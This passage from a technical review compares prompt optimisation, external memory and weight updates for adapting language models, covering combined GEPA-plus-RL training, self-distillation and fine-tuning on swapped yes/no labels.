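For tasks where the amounts of information are unknown, Chlon and Huang offer a statistical test that works like a series of bets. An imaginary bettor starts with one unit of money and stakes part of it on each new question, betting that a particular method will predict the answer better. If that method is no better, the chance that the money ever grows 40-fold is at most 2.5%. In simulations where no method was better, the test wrongly identified a winner at most 3.3% of the time. A user could apply the test to a reversal if all the test questions follow the new convention.

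The guarantees are of little help there. It takes only one bit to specify which of two conventions applies, and that fits in any prompt and in almost any set of trainable weights. Neither method's storage limit would matter, so the result would depend on decoding loss, which the theory defines but doesn't predict.

### Fast changes in the prompt, slow changes in the weights

*Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) combines the two methods, alternating between improving the prompt with GEPA and updating the weights by reinforcement learning. In each cycle, a separate language model criticises the main model's attempts and proposes new instructions. The system keeps four to eight prompts that work well on different problems, then makes six updates to the weights using all of these prompts.

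They compared this with reinforcement learning alone, mostly on Qwen3-8B. The combination reached the same peak accuracy in a third as many training steps on two tasks, predicting the output of computer programs and checking claims against several documents. On mathematics it needed about 70% as many. Curves fitted to the results suggest that it would also level off at a higher accuracy than reinforcement learning alone, at 47.4% versus 43.0% on programs and 25.0% versus 17.3% on checking claims.

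How much the prompt and the weights each contributed depended on the task. On claim checking, the trained weights with the original prompt scored 11.6%, the original weights with the improved prompt scored 10.6%, and the trained weights with the improved prompt scored 21.2%. In mathematics, almost all of the improvement came from training the weights.

The prompt seems to help most when the model hardly ever succeeds at first. In a puzzle about finding a path between two points, reinforcement learning alone made almost no progress for about 250 steps, but combining it with prompt improvement began to earn rewards after about 50. Criticism of a failed path can identify where it went wrong, information that a reward of zero barely provides. Once better prompts had produced a few successes, reinforcement learning could strengthen the behavior that led to them. This fits the earlier finding that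 the number of groups containing a success predicts whether a model learns to switch tools.

Tiwari and colleagues also tested whether models already trained on mathematics could learn a new task, checking claims, through ordinary reinforcement learning. The model with the combined training learned about as well as one with no earlier training. The score of the model trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning alone fell to almost 0% within 40 steps and stayed there. When the first task was physics instead, the difference was much smaller, with final scores of 24.2% for the combined training and 19.9% for reinforcement learning alone. The combined training probably helped because the prompt captured part of what was learned from the first task, so the weights changed less.

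In another run, the task changed every 200 steps. On the second task, predicting program output, reinforcement learning alone improved from 18.5% to at most 21.1%, while the combination reached 39.8%. These comparisons count training steps but not the extra work of improving the prompts. Only the combination received written criticism from a second model, so some of its advantage may come from better feedback.

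Another approach, SDFT, uses prompts to train the weights. In its original form, described in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), the teacher is the model with a demonstration in its prompt, and the student is the same model without the demonstration. The student writes an answer, and training moves its predictions towards the teacher's. This requires demonstrations but no reward. It also needs only one generated answer per prompt, while GRPO needs a group. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* tested a modified version whose teacher was the model from the previous stage, so its results may not apply to the original method.

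### Could memory make weight updates unnecessary?

The best argument for relying on long prompts and external memory is that text is easy to correct. A developer can read a stored note, change it or delete it without risking the model's other abilities. A system can also keep far more records than fit in the prompt and look up only the relevant ones, which avoids the window limit in Chlon and Huang's theory. A memory of 100 recent images was enough for one transformer to handle 7,000 pixel permutations, although training had first taught it to use that memory. GPT-6 Astra also scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's context-management features, which suggests that better records can replace some learning.

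Those who think weight updates remain necessary can reply that a model may have information without being able to use it. The 27B Gemma model couldn't determine whether the number of ones was odd or even with 300 examples in its prompt, but 100 examples were enough when its weights could be updated. Looking up more examples would hardly have helped. GPT-2's results with passages that fitted in its context window support the same point. Tiwari and colleagues take a middle position, arguing that the weights need not absorb everything specific to a task.

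The Gemma result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model had to answer without reasoning in writing or running code. A current model could keep a written count or write a two-line program, and might then need no examples. None of the comparisons in this section tested prompting on the leading models of 2026, so they may underestimate how well prompting now works. But even a capable model has to recognize that a stored note applies and follow it, which smaller models often failed to do when an instruction contradicted their usual behavior.

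It is reasonable to use memory for changes that a short note can express and the model already has the skill to follow, and to change the weights when the task takes practice. A note is suitable for a swapped pair of labels if the model can reliably reverse its answers. It might not be suitable for reversed steering, because a controller that has to react within milliseconds has no time to read a note and reason about it.

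### Reversed labels

Of these studies, only *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* compares the two methods on reversed conventions, in the test with swapped yes/no answers mentioned earlier. Fine-tuning Gemma-2 27B worked much better than prompting it, and combining the two methods worked especially well. With fewer than ten examples, fine-tuning also seemed to be ahead, but only because it was still close to guessing. The models with examples in their prompts were working out the right answer and then giving it its usual name, which the swap had made wrong.

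The researchers then added a sentence to the training and test prompts saying that all the answers were flipped. This considerably improved both fine-tuning and the combined method. They did not report how the model did with the same sentence but no fine-tuning, so we don't know whether fine-tuning was needed. The much newer Qwen model with 27 billion weights, when told to reverse its sentiment labels, did so almost every time without any examples.

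The other comparisons test new tasks or new facts. Changed facts look more like a reversed convention, because the old answer becomes wrong, but 500 changed facts must each be learned separately, while a reversed convention is a single rule that also applies to cases the model has never seen. GRPO's small lead on Wikipedia facts is therefore no reason to expect it to learn swapped labels best, especially since reinforcement learning can fail completely when the model almost never tries the new answer.

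A better test would give one current model the same flipped examples through prompting and through fine-tuning, with and without an instruction, and then restore the old labels. A prompted model would not need to relearn them, because the user can delete the flipped examples. A fine-tuned model would, unless a copy had been saved before fine-tuning, and the number of examples it needed would measure its savings.
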